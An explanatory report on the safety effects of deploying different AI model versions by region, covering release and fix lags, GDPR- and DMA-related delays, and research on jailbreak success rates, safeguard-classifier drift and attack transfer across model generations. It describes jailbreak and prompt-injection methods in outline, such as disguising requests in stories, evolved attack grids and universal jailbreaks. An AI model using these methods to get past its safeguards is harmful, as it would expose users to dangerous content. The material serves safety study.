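# Safety consequences of deploying different AI model versions in different jurisdictions

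## What a regional version of an AI model is

A product may use different AI models in different countries, even for the same feature. In the United States, Tesla drivers can hold down the voice button on the steering wheel to talk to Grok, a chatbot from xAI, which also processes the conversation, according to Tesla's *Grok* support page. In mainland China, the same long press opens Doubao, a large language model from the Chinese firm ByteDance, as Xinhua reported in *Tesla integrates Chinese Doubao AI model for in-vehicle systems* (2026).

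Cheng reports in *Why Tesla chose ByteDance's Doubao for its AI push in China* that Tesla began sending Doubao to its cars in China on 31 July 2026, after nearly a year of regulatory filings, validation and implementation. Doubao runs there as a standalone app, mostly separate from the car's core controls, while Grok in North America has gradually gained access to more of the vehicle's functions. A trick that makes a chatbot misbehave can do more damage if the chatbot can also control parts of the car.

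Chinese drivers also have their own rules. Tesla's *特斯拉车机语音助手使用条款* (2025), the terms of use for the voice assistant in Chinese cars, forbid content that opposes the basic principles of the constitution or damages national honour, alongside more familiar bans on terrorism and pornography. Tesla says that outside services generate the chat replies and that it does not modify them. The terms assign open-ended chat to a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and voice commands to Doubao. According to Cheng, the software released a year later contained only Doubao.

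A regional version is a model or AI product whose weights, training, filters or features differ from those offered elsewhere because of where people use it. Doubao in a Tesla is an extreme case. Other regional versions are much closer to the lead version, the one the developer tests most and updates first.

### The parts of a deployed system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) distinguishes AI models from AI systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. ChatGPT could therefore behave differently in two countries even if it used the same models in both.

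The core of any such system is its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of a neural network influence one another. Developers adjust them during training. Pre-training on enormous amounts of text, images or audio produces a general base model, from which developers make their finished variants. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour, for instance to make it better at reading X-rays or to make it refuse dangerous requests. This stage needs much less computing power but a good deal of human labour.

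Those costs partly explain where regional differences appear. Few companies would train a separate base model for one country, but a separate round of fine-tuning is more affordable, and changes outside the weights are usually cheaper still.

The easiest way to make a regional version is to change the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An operator can write a different prompt for each country, for example to specify which language to prefer or which topics to avoid, and can revise it in minutes without retraining the model.

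A safeguard classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It works outside the main model, so a company can run the same weights with a strict classifier in one market and none in another, giving users quite different protection under the same product name. Even an identical classifier may not protect every country equally. Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose AI tends to perform worse in languages other than English, and there is no obvious reason classifiers would be an exception.

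Tools and features determine what the system can do besides produce text, such as search the web, remember earlier conversations, or set a car's route. Removing one usually limits the harm that a misled model can do, but some features are protections, and users in a region without them are less protected.

Another part is the hosting platform, meaning the computers that run the weights and whoever operates them, which may be the developer, a cloud company or the owner of a phone. Hosting largely determines who can install a fix. A developer that serves a model from its own data centres can change it for everybody at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot change the copies already on other people's machines, and whoever runs those copies can do so without a system prompt or a classifier.

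All of these parts change after release. Developers gather feedback and keep improving their systems, often through further fine-tuning, so two versions that were identical at launch can become different if only one receives the updates.

### Six kinds of regional difference

A company that treats one region differently has roughly six options, and it can use several of them at once.

- *Withheld*: people in the region never get the model, or lose it. US export controls led Anthropic to pull its model Fable, until then widely available, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI.
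- *Delayed*: the model arrives later than elsewhere. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached its web app in the EU 71 days after the US release, although European software developers could build on it from the start, as *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* also records.
- *Stripped of a feature*: the product arrives with something missing. Apple left its new assistant, Siri AI, out of its 2026 iPhone and iPad software in the EU but not out of its Mac software there, a decision that Apple, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), attributed to an EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act.
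- *Filtered by local law*: an extra layer removes or changes what the law forbids. Alibaba was building such a layer for Apple's models on Chinese devices, according to a Bloomberg story that MacRumors summarised in *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025).
- *Fine-tuned for a country*: the developer trains the model further on local material. The nearest example is a ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates local curricula, a pilot that OpenAI described in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) without specifying whether it involved further training or only instructions and reference material.
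- *Replaced by another developer's model*: the product keeps its name and the model inside it is someone else's. Alibaba's Qwen is to handle text and image requests within Apple's software in China, as Xinhua reported in *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026).

Apple's Chinese product shows how these combine. It is late, lacks a feature and depends partly on another company's model. Apple unveiled Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in 2024. On 2 December 2026, the first of these features for mainland China were still scheduled for later that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026). They come with Qwen and initially without Siri AI. Hüber's *Qwen-Chatbot* reported in November that Siri AI was also missing in the EU.

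A model's region also does not always match the user's location. According to Xinhua, the Qwen feature is open to people who bought a suitable iPhone in China, and to people whose device location and Apple account are both set to China. Taken literally, that rule lets someone who bought a phone in Shanghai keep the feature in Paris, but excludes a French visitor to Shanghai with a French phone and a French account. Two people in the same place can therefore be using different systems, and a count of users by country will not show exactly how many people use each version.

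Users may have trouble telling which version they have. OpenAI's policy allows localisation to affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. Where the law requires an omission, OpenAI has promised that ChatGPT will state in each response what type of information is missing and why. The policy is a commitment and does not show how ChatGPT behaves in practice. The notices also cover only legally required omissions, so users would not learn from them that their version has older weights or a weaker classifier.

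The effect on safety depends heavily on which part the company has changed. A filter on top of unchanged weights leaves the model's own refusals as they were. Fine-tuning alters the weights that those refusals depend on, so it can weaken the refusals even when the developer only wanted to teach the model a school syllabus. If the company substitutes a different model, such as Doubao for Grok, the flaws found in one can't be assumed to exist in the other. If it withholds a model, people may keep using an older one or switch to a competitor's.

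### Known weaknesses and attack success rates

Bengio and colleagues define a vulnerability as a flaw that a malicious actor could exploit to cause harm. Security specialists call a vulnerability that is unknown to the provider a zero-day, because the provider has had no days to repair it. A known weakness, by contrast, is a safety or security flaw that somebody has discovered but nobody has fixed in a version still in use. When a model has regional versions, a known weakness may remain in one version after the developer has repaired it in another.

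Many of these weaknesses allow a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, an attacker may put a forbidden request inside a story or split it into several innocent-looking questions. Testers try a set of these attacks and report the attack success rate, the share that make the model give a harmful answer. If 14 out of 200 attacks succeed, the rate is 7%.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Suppose each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working. The chance of at least one success in ten is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which equals one half when *p* is about 0.067. The same safeguards would therefore show a success rate of roughly 7% in a test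 with single attempts and 50% in a test with ten. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the actual relation is more complicated, but comparisons between countries still need to account for the number of attempts. A regional version with a rate of 7% may be no safer than a lead version with a rate of 50% if the testers counted attempts differently. The rates are also not comparable if the safeguard classifier was on for one version and off for the other.

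Developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that a system still has some protection if one fails. A regional version may lack one of these safeguards. Attacks on the complete system can then succeed at a different rate than attacks on the lead version, even if the two models score the same when tested on their own.

### Release lag and fix lag

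Release lag is the time between a model's first release and its release in a given region. For example, Grok came to Teslas in the United States in July 2025 and to those in Europe later, as heise online reported in *Tesla releases AI chatbot Grok for vehicles in Europe*. Fix lag is the time between a safety fix in the lead version and the same fix in a regional version. Public debate is mostly about release lag, which is much easier to notice than a missing fix because people can see when a product is not for sale.

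OpenAI's age prediction shows how a fix lag can arise, although it was a new protection and not the repair of a specific flaw. The feature estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, from signals such as the account's age and the hours its owner is active, and then limits material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 and said in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it would reach the EU "in the coming weeks to account for regional requirements". After the launch, OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* still promised it only "soon". European teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up already had extra safeguards, but those who had lied about it had to wait for the feature that might have caught them. The region's own requirements delayed a protection, so stricter rules do not always make a product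 safer.

The two lags can have opposite effects. In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model on day 0, someone discovers a jailbreak on day 20, and the developer fixes the lead version on day 30.

| Version | Model arrives | Repair arrives | Days in use with the known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead version | Day 0 | Day 30 | 10 |
| Late, already repaired | Day 71 | With the model | 0 |
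| On time, slow repair | Day 0 | Day 120 | 100 |
| Late, in its original state | Day 71 | Day 120 | 49 |

The region that waited 71 days for a repaired model is never exposed to the flaw, while the region that got the model on time is exposed for a hundred days. A delay does not always have this benefit, because if the developer froze the regional version early, perhaps so that a regulator could examine it, users may receive the original flaw long after its discovery, as in the last row. The zero in the second row also covers only this jailbreak. People there spent the 71 days using something else, quite possibly an older model with its own weaknesses.

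A release date is weak evidence of how safe a regional version is. Judging its safety requires knowing which weaknesses remain, how and how quickly fixes reach it, and whether a test of the lead version provides any evidence about the version people in the region use.

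## How often models are delayed or withheld by region, and why

About nine in ten of the language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026 reached the EU no later than the US, and the rest arrived later or not at all. This count comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, for which GovAI's researchers compared the availability of 375 releases in the EU and the UK with their availability in the US. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

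| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for the model ranked highest at the time | 71 days, web app only | none |

The researchers also report 68 cases of delay or withholding in total. Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which together match that total to within rounding. The total therefore almost certainly counts the EU and the UK separately, and a model affected in both appears twice. The number of different models affected would be about 41 if every model affected in the UK was also affected in the EU, and higher otherwise.

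### What counts as a delay

The 11% figure includes both late releases and releases that never happened. The study's published summary also sets no minimum number of days for a delay, so readers can't work out a typical wait from the percentage.

A single model can also have several release dates. The researchers give only one case in which the EU waited for the model then ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks. That model, Claude 3 Opus, was late only as a web app, and people in the EU could have used it from the first day through another company's product. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical study of open-weight releases, recommends recording four milestones for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and when a particular group can actually deploy it. Kimi K3, a model from the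 Chinese company Moonshot, reached the first two on 16 July 2026 and the third eleven days later. The fourth milestone is probably the most useful for judging safety and the hardest to determine.

Meta raises the average share of releases delayed or withheld in the EU. The summary does not break the 375 releases down by company, but if Meta made a quarter of them, the other three companies together would have delayed or withheld only about 6% of theirs there. Most people who wanted the strongest available model waited briefly or not at all.

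The researchers report that delays have generally become less common. They suggest this is because the companies have grown from research groups into commercial firms with compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to chatbots. They found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that its developer delayed or withheld from the EU or the UK. Developers released some models in that period, including GPT 5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. Anthropic pulled Mythos, along with Fable, because of the US export controls. The researchers think American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

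### Data protection as the main cause

The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%, mainly to regulation. In nine, they point to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The summary gives no main cause for the other three.

Data protection law appears to be the largest regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. The EU's law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK largely kept after Brexit. Products that handle images, sound or live video seem to face more barriers than text products. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode launched in the UK in autumn 2024 but not in the EU (Davies, 2024), and OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in both in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

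The EU has roughly 15 more cases of delayed or withheld models than the UK, even though their data protection laws are very similar. GovAI's researchers attribute the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification there of how the rules apply to language models. Language support can't explain much of it, because the researchers found only nine non-regulatory cases in both places combined. If they are right, a regulator could shorten some delays by answering companies' questions sooner, without changing the law.

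The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any model releases. This result is weak because the Act's provisions on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the dataset and became enforceable in August 2026, after the dataset ended. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, wrote that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later.

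The study covered in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) counted model releases and did not measure how many people or firms used the models, so its data do not support the article's claim that the rules were stalling AI adoption. John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, said more narrowly in the article that policymakers should consider delays to model access as one factor when they design and apply AI rules.

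The study is least reliable in its attribution of causes. Public explanations for why a company held back a product often come from the company itself, which may prefer blaming a regulator to admitting the product wasn't finished. Davies cited experts who thought the delays could also be a way to pressure EU policymakers. The sample also leaves out Apple, xAI, Microsoft and every Chinese developer, and because the study uses the US as its baseline, it would miss a model that reached Europe first.

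### Meta's multimodal models

In 2024 Meta announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, but not in the EU. The model would handle video, audio and images as well as text. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* quoted a spokesperson, Kate McLaughlin, who blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to *Meta won’t bring future multimodal AI models to EU*, the problem was the GDPR rather than the AI Act, because Meta was unsure how to train on data from European customers while complying with the law. Meta still planned to offer EU customers a larger, text-only version of Llama 3.

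Llama is an open-weight model, so Meta could not simply switch it off in one region and instead restricted its use through the licence. The Llama 3.2 terms, from September 2024, grant no rights in the multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there, but they exempt end users of products that contain those models. Meta kept the same restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* described the Llama 4 series as released everywhere except Europe.

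The exception lets an American company put Llama 4 into an app and sell it in Madrid, but a company based in Madrid may not build the same app. A safety researcher living in Berlin has no licence to download and test the model, even though people nearby may be using it through another company's product. The restriction therefore does little to keep the model away from Europeans, and it denies a licence to some of the people best placed to find flaws in how the model behaves in European languages.

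Llama 4 also ended the compromise of 2024, because all its models accept images and Meta had no text-only version to offer. An EU company that wanted to comply with the licence had to stay with the text models of the Llama 3 generation or choose another developer. Companies willing to ignore the licence could probably still get the weights, since anyone who has downloaded them can share them.

### Apple's new Siri

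GovAI's dataset does not include Apple. On 8 June 2026, about a week after the period the dataset covers, Apple announced that it would not offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Siri AI would also be unavailable on Apple Watches there, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it. Developers in the EU would be unable to test Siri AI features for their own apps on any of these devices.

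The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to give competitors the same access that their own services have. Apple objected that as soon as it offered Siri AI in the EU, it would have to let any virtual assistant read private data and control other apps, including to send messages and make purchases. It pointed out that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary meant to let rival assistants use the same features safely. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

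Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" because nothing in the DMA forbids new products (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). In the Commission's view, Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. Regnier also appealed to security, saying in the reply quoted by *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* that Apple had been unable to develop ways for rivals to connect that met the EU's essential privacy and security standards.

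Apple and the Commission agree that Apple asked for 18 months and the Commission refused. They disagree about whether that time was a safety measure or a head start over competitors, and it could have been both. A researcher coding the case would record a regulatory cause based on Apple's statement, but a business decision based on Regnier's account. Some of GovAI's 56 regulatory cases may hide similar disputes.

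Apple's safety argument concerns other companies' assistants with deep access to a phone, not flaws in Siri AI itself, which Apple offers to EU users on Macs and on its Vision Pro headset, where the company does not count as a gatekeeper. The danger is real, since an assistant that reads incoming messages may follow instructions an attacker has planted in them. But Apple gains commercially from keeping rivals out, and a hijacked Siri AI could do much the same damage.

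Observers have doubted Apple's official reason for the delay. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) called it a pretext, arguing that Apple could have launched without certain extras, as Google does with its Gemini assistant, and that the software probably wasn't finished anyway. According to van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026), Mark Gurman of Bloomberg sees the delay as an attempt to pressure Brussels and thought in early October that it would last at least about five more months.

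The tone has since softened, as it had briefly before. In July, iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026) reported on talks between Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. In late October Apple again spoke of constructive cooperation. On 8 December 2026, Siri AI was still absent from EU iPhones and iPads, 85 days after Apple (2026) released its major software updates on 14 September. EU users had by then waited two weeks longer than they had for Claude 3 Opus on the web. The dispute had also kept a new product, the Homeview smart display, out of the EU. Cook's successor, John Ternus, said in Berlin that Apple wanted to make Siri AI available to everyone in a way that preserved privacy and security, but he gave no date, as trend's *KI-Siri* (2026) reported.

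### What people use instead

The safety effect of withholding a model depends heavily on what people do without it. The best-known natural experiment began at the end of March 2023, when the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the first days of the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing censorship in Italy, compared with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mixture of other countries chosen to match Italy before the ban. They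 tracked the use of these tools through Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

The productivity result is weaker than the evidence of circumvention. A later paper by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), examined daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence of circumvention is also indirect, since searches and Tor traffic cannot show how many people reached ChatGPT or how many gave up and used another chatbot.

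People seem to get round longer restrictions as well. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) used ChatGPT's favourite words, such as "delve", to estimate how often researchers had used it in scientific preprints. It put the figure at about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and found higher use in countries where OpenAI did not offer the service, including China and Russia. The gap appeared before China's first major legal language model became widely available, so a domestic chatbot that favours the same words probably doesn't explain it. However, scientists are better than most people at getting round a block, and they have unusually strong reasons to want help with English.

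Both studies concern ChatGPT when it had few good competitors. People now have many more alternatives. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats the arrival of alternatives as a hazard, meaning the rate at which people who lack a model obtain an adequate substitute. On this account, DeepSeek's release of its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025 raised the hazard for several groups and shortened any advantage an American developer could gain by withholding a model.

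Substitutes can shorten the time a user goes without a withheld model. As a rough calculation, suppose a company withholds a model for five months and a user finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of 0.5 per month. The user then goes without for an average of (1 − e^(−0.5 × 5)) / 0.5 months, or about 1.8. If the rate doubles, the average falls to about one month. The same arithmetic applies to someone who wants a model for harmful purposes, so withholding provides less protection as substitutes improve.

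Withholding a product can still protect people, because those who never receive it cannot lose data by using it, and a block gives a regulator leverage. When ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April 2023, OpenAI had added an age check, a clearer privacy notice and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training. These changes also benefited users who were unaware of the dispute. TechRepublic reported that BEUC, a European consumer organisation, and the privacy group noyb argue more generally that developers should build products that uphold their customers' safety and privacy.

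Withholding a tool may lead people to use one with less protection, although not every substitute has less. Someone who reaches the lead version through a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from another country, gets the developer's newest safeguards. However, they may miss protections meant for local users, and they must trust the VPN company with their connection. An iPhone owner in the EU who uses an ordinary chatbot app instead of Siri AI gives it less control over the phone, so a successful attack may do less harm. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may have no safeguard classifier.

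Neither the Italian data nor the preprints show which of these routes most people take, or how often the substitutes give harmful answers. The evidence contradicts the assumption that people simply wait, but it doesn't establish that withholding a model makes them less safe overall. The effect probably differs between a four-week block and one with no end date. A short block that leads to better privacy controls may well be worth a few weeks of VPN use. An open-ended restriction such as Meta's is harder to justify, because the companies that respect it may keep building on a text model from 2024 while developers elsewhere move to newer ones.

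## What known weaknesses older and stripped-down models keep

An EU company that respects Meta's licence may still be building on a text-only Llama model from 2024. People have had two years to look for that model's flaws, and Meta has since released newer models, but tests of successive versions only partly support the assumption that older models are less safe. Several models became easier to attack when their developers updated them. A region that missed one of those updates would have been better off, at least against the attacks in the test.

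### How a version becomes less safe without changing

A model version left unchanged for a year will answer the same request much as it did at the start. Its safety can still decline, because attackers learn more about it and the filters around it go out of date.

A model's safety usually begins to decline when people publish attacks. From early 2023 to 2024, the website JailbreakChat let users upload jailbreaks and vote on which ones worked, and it listed the most popular first. Anyone with access to an affected model could copy one.

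Developers respond to published attacks by repairing their current models. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues adapted published attacks because providers tend to block the exact wording of well-known ones. A regional version that misses those repairs remains exposed. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model, but the exposure eventually ends for hosted models because developers switch old versions off. Pal noted in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), for example, that Google had retired all its Gemini 1.5 models by September 2025.

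Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest attacks, while a developer can retrain a separate safeguard classifier every week. They also measured what happens when developers don't retrain the classifier.

Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks come from archived copies of JailbreakChat. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random. About half the draws favoured the prompts with the most votes, as a novice might, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. The harmless requests come from real conversations with a chatbot. The researchers trained a classifier on the first month and, without updating it, tested it on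 the following nine months.

The share of jailbreaks that the classifier missed rose from 0.2% at the beginning to 5.5% at the end, measured at a setting that wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand.

Piet and colleagues kept the classifier current without further human labelling. Each week, they had it label the new requests and retrained it on those labels. Over the whole period, the retrained classifier missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the frozen one. A developer that already does this for its lead version could probably send the retrained classifier to other regions with little extra effort. However, retraining only kept up with gradual change. When the researchers tried two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the data, the retrained classifier caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that drew harmful answers.

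The size of the decline is specific to this experiment. The daily mix of attacks is partly simulated from votes, and it includes only general-purpose jailbreaks written by hand that fit in a single message. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier. Attackers who probe a filter and adjust to it would probably make it fail sooner. However, to break into a frozen regional version, an attacker needs a prompt that is new enough for the old filter to miss and still effective against the old weights.

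### Replaying attacks across four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested whether attacks found on one version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, work on others. Mitra ran a program that evolved attacks separately against one model from each of four generations. The program kept a grid of 288 slots, each for a different combination of tactic, disguise and type of harm. It repeatedly altered and recombined attacks and kept the highest-scoring one in each slot. Another AI model judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer was harmful and not a refusal.

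After three such searches per generation, Mitra replayed every collection of attacks, word for word, on the other three generations. In the resulting four-by-four table, each row is the generation on which the program found the attacks, and each column is the generation that received them. The diagonal shows how well attacks worked on the model they were made for, and the other cells show how well they transferred. The summary below gives the main results for each receiving generation, along with its response to 400 plain harmful requests.

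| Model attacked | Plain harmful requests | Attacks found on this model | Attacks found on other generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024, 7 billion parameters) | 5.2% | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% |
| Gemma 2 (2024, 9 billion) | 5.2% | 19.0% | at most 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 (2025, 12 billion) | 11.3% | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Gemma 4 (2026, 31 billion) | 4.6% | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% |

Attacks rarely transferred in either direction. Some of the drop in success rate comes from the method, because each collection contains attacks that had worked on one particular model. Even so, the replayed attacks succeeded less often on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 than plain requests did, although the mix of requests differed.

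An old model version is at risk mainly from attacks made for that version. Suppose a region stays on Gemma 3 while the lead version moves to Gemma 4. Attacks made for Gemma 3 succeed about a third of the time on Gemma 3 but only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, so the region keeps a known weakness. Attacks that people later discover on Gemma 4 add little to the region's risk, because few of them work on Gemma 3.

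Attackers can adapt old attacks instead of reusing their wording, though. Timm and colleagues did this with published attacks because the underlying mechanism carries over better than the exact prompt. In Mitra's data, the older models also seem to have given attackers a better starting point. Replayed attacks avoided a refusal about half the time on Gemma 1 and 44% to 46% of the time on Gemma 3, although most of the answers were harmless, compared with 14% to 18% of the time on Gemma 4. An attacker who has an old model's weights also need not wait for someone else to publish an attack, since each search took only about four hours on two graphics processors.

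A newer model generation can be less safe than the one before it. A region that stayed on Gemma 2 when others moved to Gemma 3 would have had the more resistant model. Attack success rates for particular harms changed even more. For cybercrime, they went from 47% on Gemma 2 to 83% on Gemma 3, then 2% on Gemma 4. For misinformation, they went from 17% to 80%, then 53%, so Gemma 2 resisted misinformation requests better than Gemma 4 but was much worse on cybercrime.

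These differences rest on only three searches per model, too few for a permutation test to give strong evidence. Every search against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, and the test calculates how often chance alone would separate two models' results this cleanly. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those are the observed split and its mirror image. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so Mitra claims no statistical significance.

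Gemma 3's weakness is probably real, since it also showed up with plain requests. The exact percentages are less certain, because when a larger model rechecked 46 answers that the original judge had classified as harmful, it classified 34 of them as harmful. Each generation was larger than the previous one, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of age and size.

### Updates that made models easier to attack

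*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared four image-capable models with their successors. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 harmful prompts, half of them text only and half combining text with an image. Human annotators gave more than 82,000 ratings of how harmful the answers were.

| Older → newer model | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
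| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

The newer GPT and Claude models gave harmful answers more often than their predecessors, while the newer models from Mistral (Pixtral) and Alibaba (Qwen) gave them less often. The company often mattered more than the version. For example, both Claude models gave harmful answers far less often than either Pixtral model.

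These rates come from the paper's appendix and match the changes that Ford and colleagues report. The main text gives different rates for the older models, which would make the increases for GPT and Claude larger and erase the improvement for Qwen. The attack success rate counts any harmful content, including mild cases, and different groups of annotators rated the two generations of models.

Part of the increase seems to come from the newer GPT and Claude models refusing far fewer prompts outright. A model that refuses almost everything suspicious does well on this kind of test but frustrates people with legitimate questions. A developer may accept some loss of resistance to make its model more willing to answer. A region that stays on the older version then has a more cautious model that also refuses more legitimate questions.

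Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar reversal in newer Claude models. Franco attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two automated methods, and counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five AI judges agreed. The success rate fell from 5.8% for Opus 4.8 to 2.7% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% for Fable 5.1. On these figures, a region still using either older model would have been safer than one that had moved to Fable 5.1, although the result for Opus 4.8 reverses if only two judges need to agree.

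The rise is harder to interpret because Franco used a different AI model to write the attacks against Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker could explain part of the rise, but not easily why the success rate for requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% to 5.5% under one of the two methods. Fable 5.1 also answered 76% of the attacks in some form, compared with 56% for Fable 5. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

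Other comparisons are just as mixed. *JailMeter* (2026), which counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains concrete and complete harmful content, reports that attacks generally succeed less often against newer Llama and GPT models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested models that carry out tasks themselves, using the same 40 scenarios for old and new models from nine product families. Violations fell in five of the newer models and rose in four.

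### One version behind or several

Timm and colleagues looked for more powerful attacks. Their leaderboard counts universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompts that work on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known components and had an expert design another 500.

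None of these attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but 385 of the 500 expert-designed attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one area. The previous version, Grok 4.3, was open to ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats, which Grok 4.5 eliminated. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was open to about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

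Opus 4.8 can get a perfect result in Timm and colleagues' test and still fail 5.8% of the time in Franco's because the tests measure different things. Franco counted single harmful answers across a wide range of subjects, and one of the attack methods adapted to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive methods and looked for prompts that work across almost all of a dangerous field.

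Their results suggest that being one version behind reduces safety only slightly if the developer already had strong safeguards, but being several versions behind may reduce it much more. The report attributes the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed with Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. A model from 2024 predates both. A developer could put a current classifier in front of an old model, but only where it controls the hosting.

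### Insecure code

An AI model can also harm honest users by writing code that attackers can exploit. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave 119 programming tasks to 32 models from seven families, covering three successive releases in each family. Each model attempted every task 100 times. One set of tests checked whether the program worked, and another ran it against a malicious input.

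The researchers subtracted the share of programs that were both working and secure from the share that worked. The difference is the chance that a single attempt produces a program that works but is insecure. Programmers are likely to miss this kind of flaw.

The case for newer models is stronger in secure coding. In every family, the newest release wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the first release did. The share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from about 30% with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a programmer left on GPT-4o would get such a program more than twice as often. Some of this improvement may not be real, because newer models could have seen the test tasks during training.

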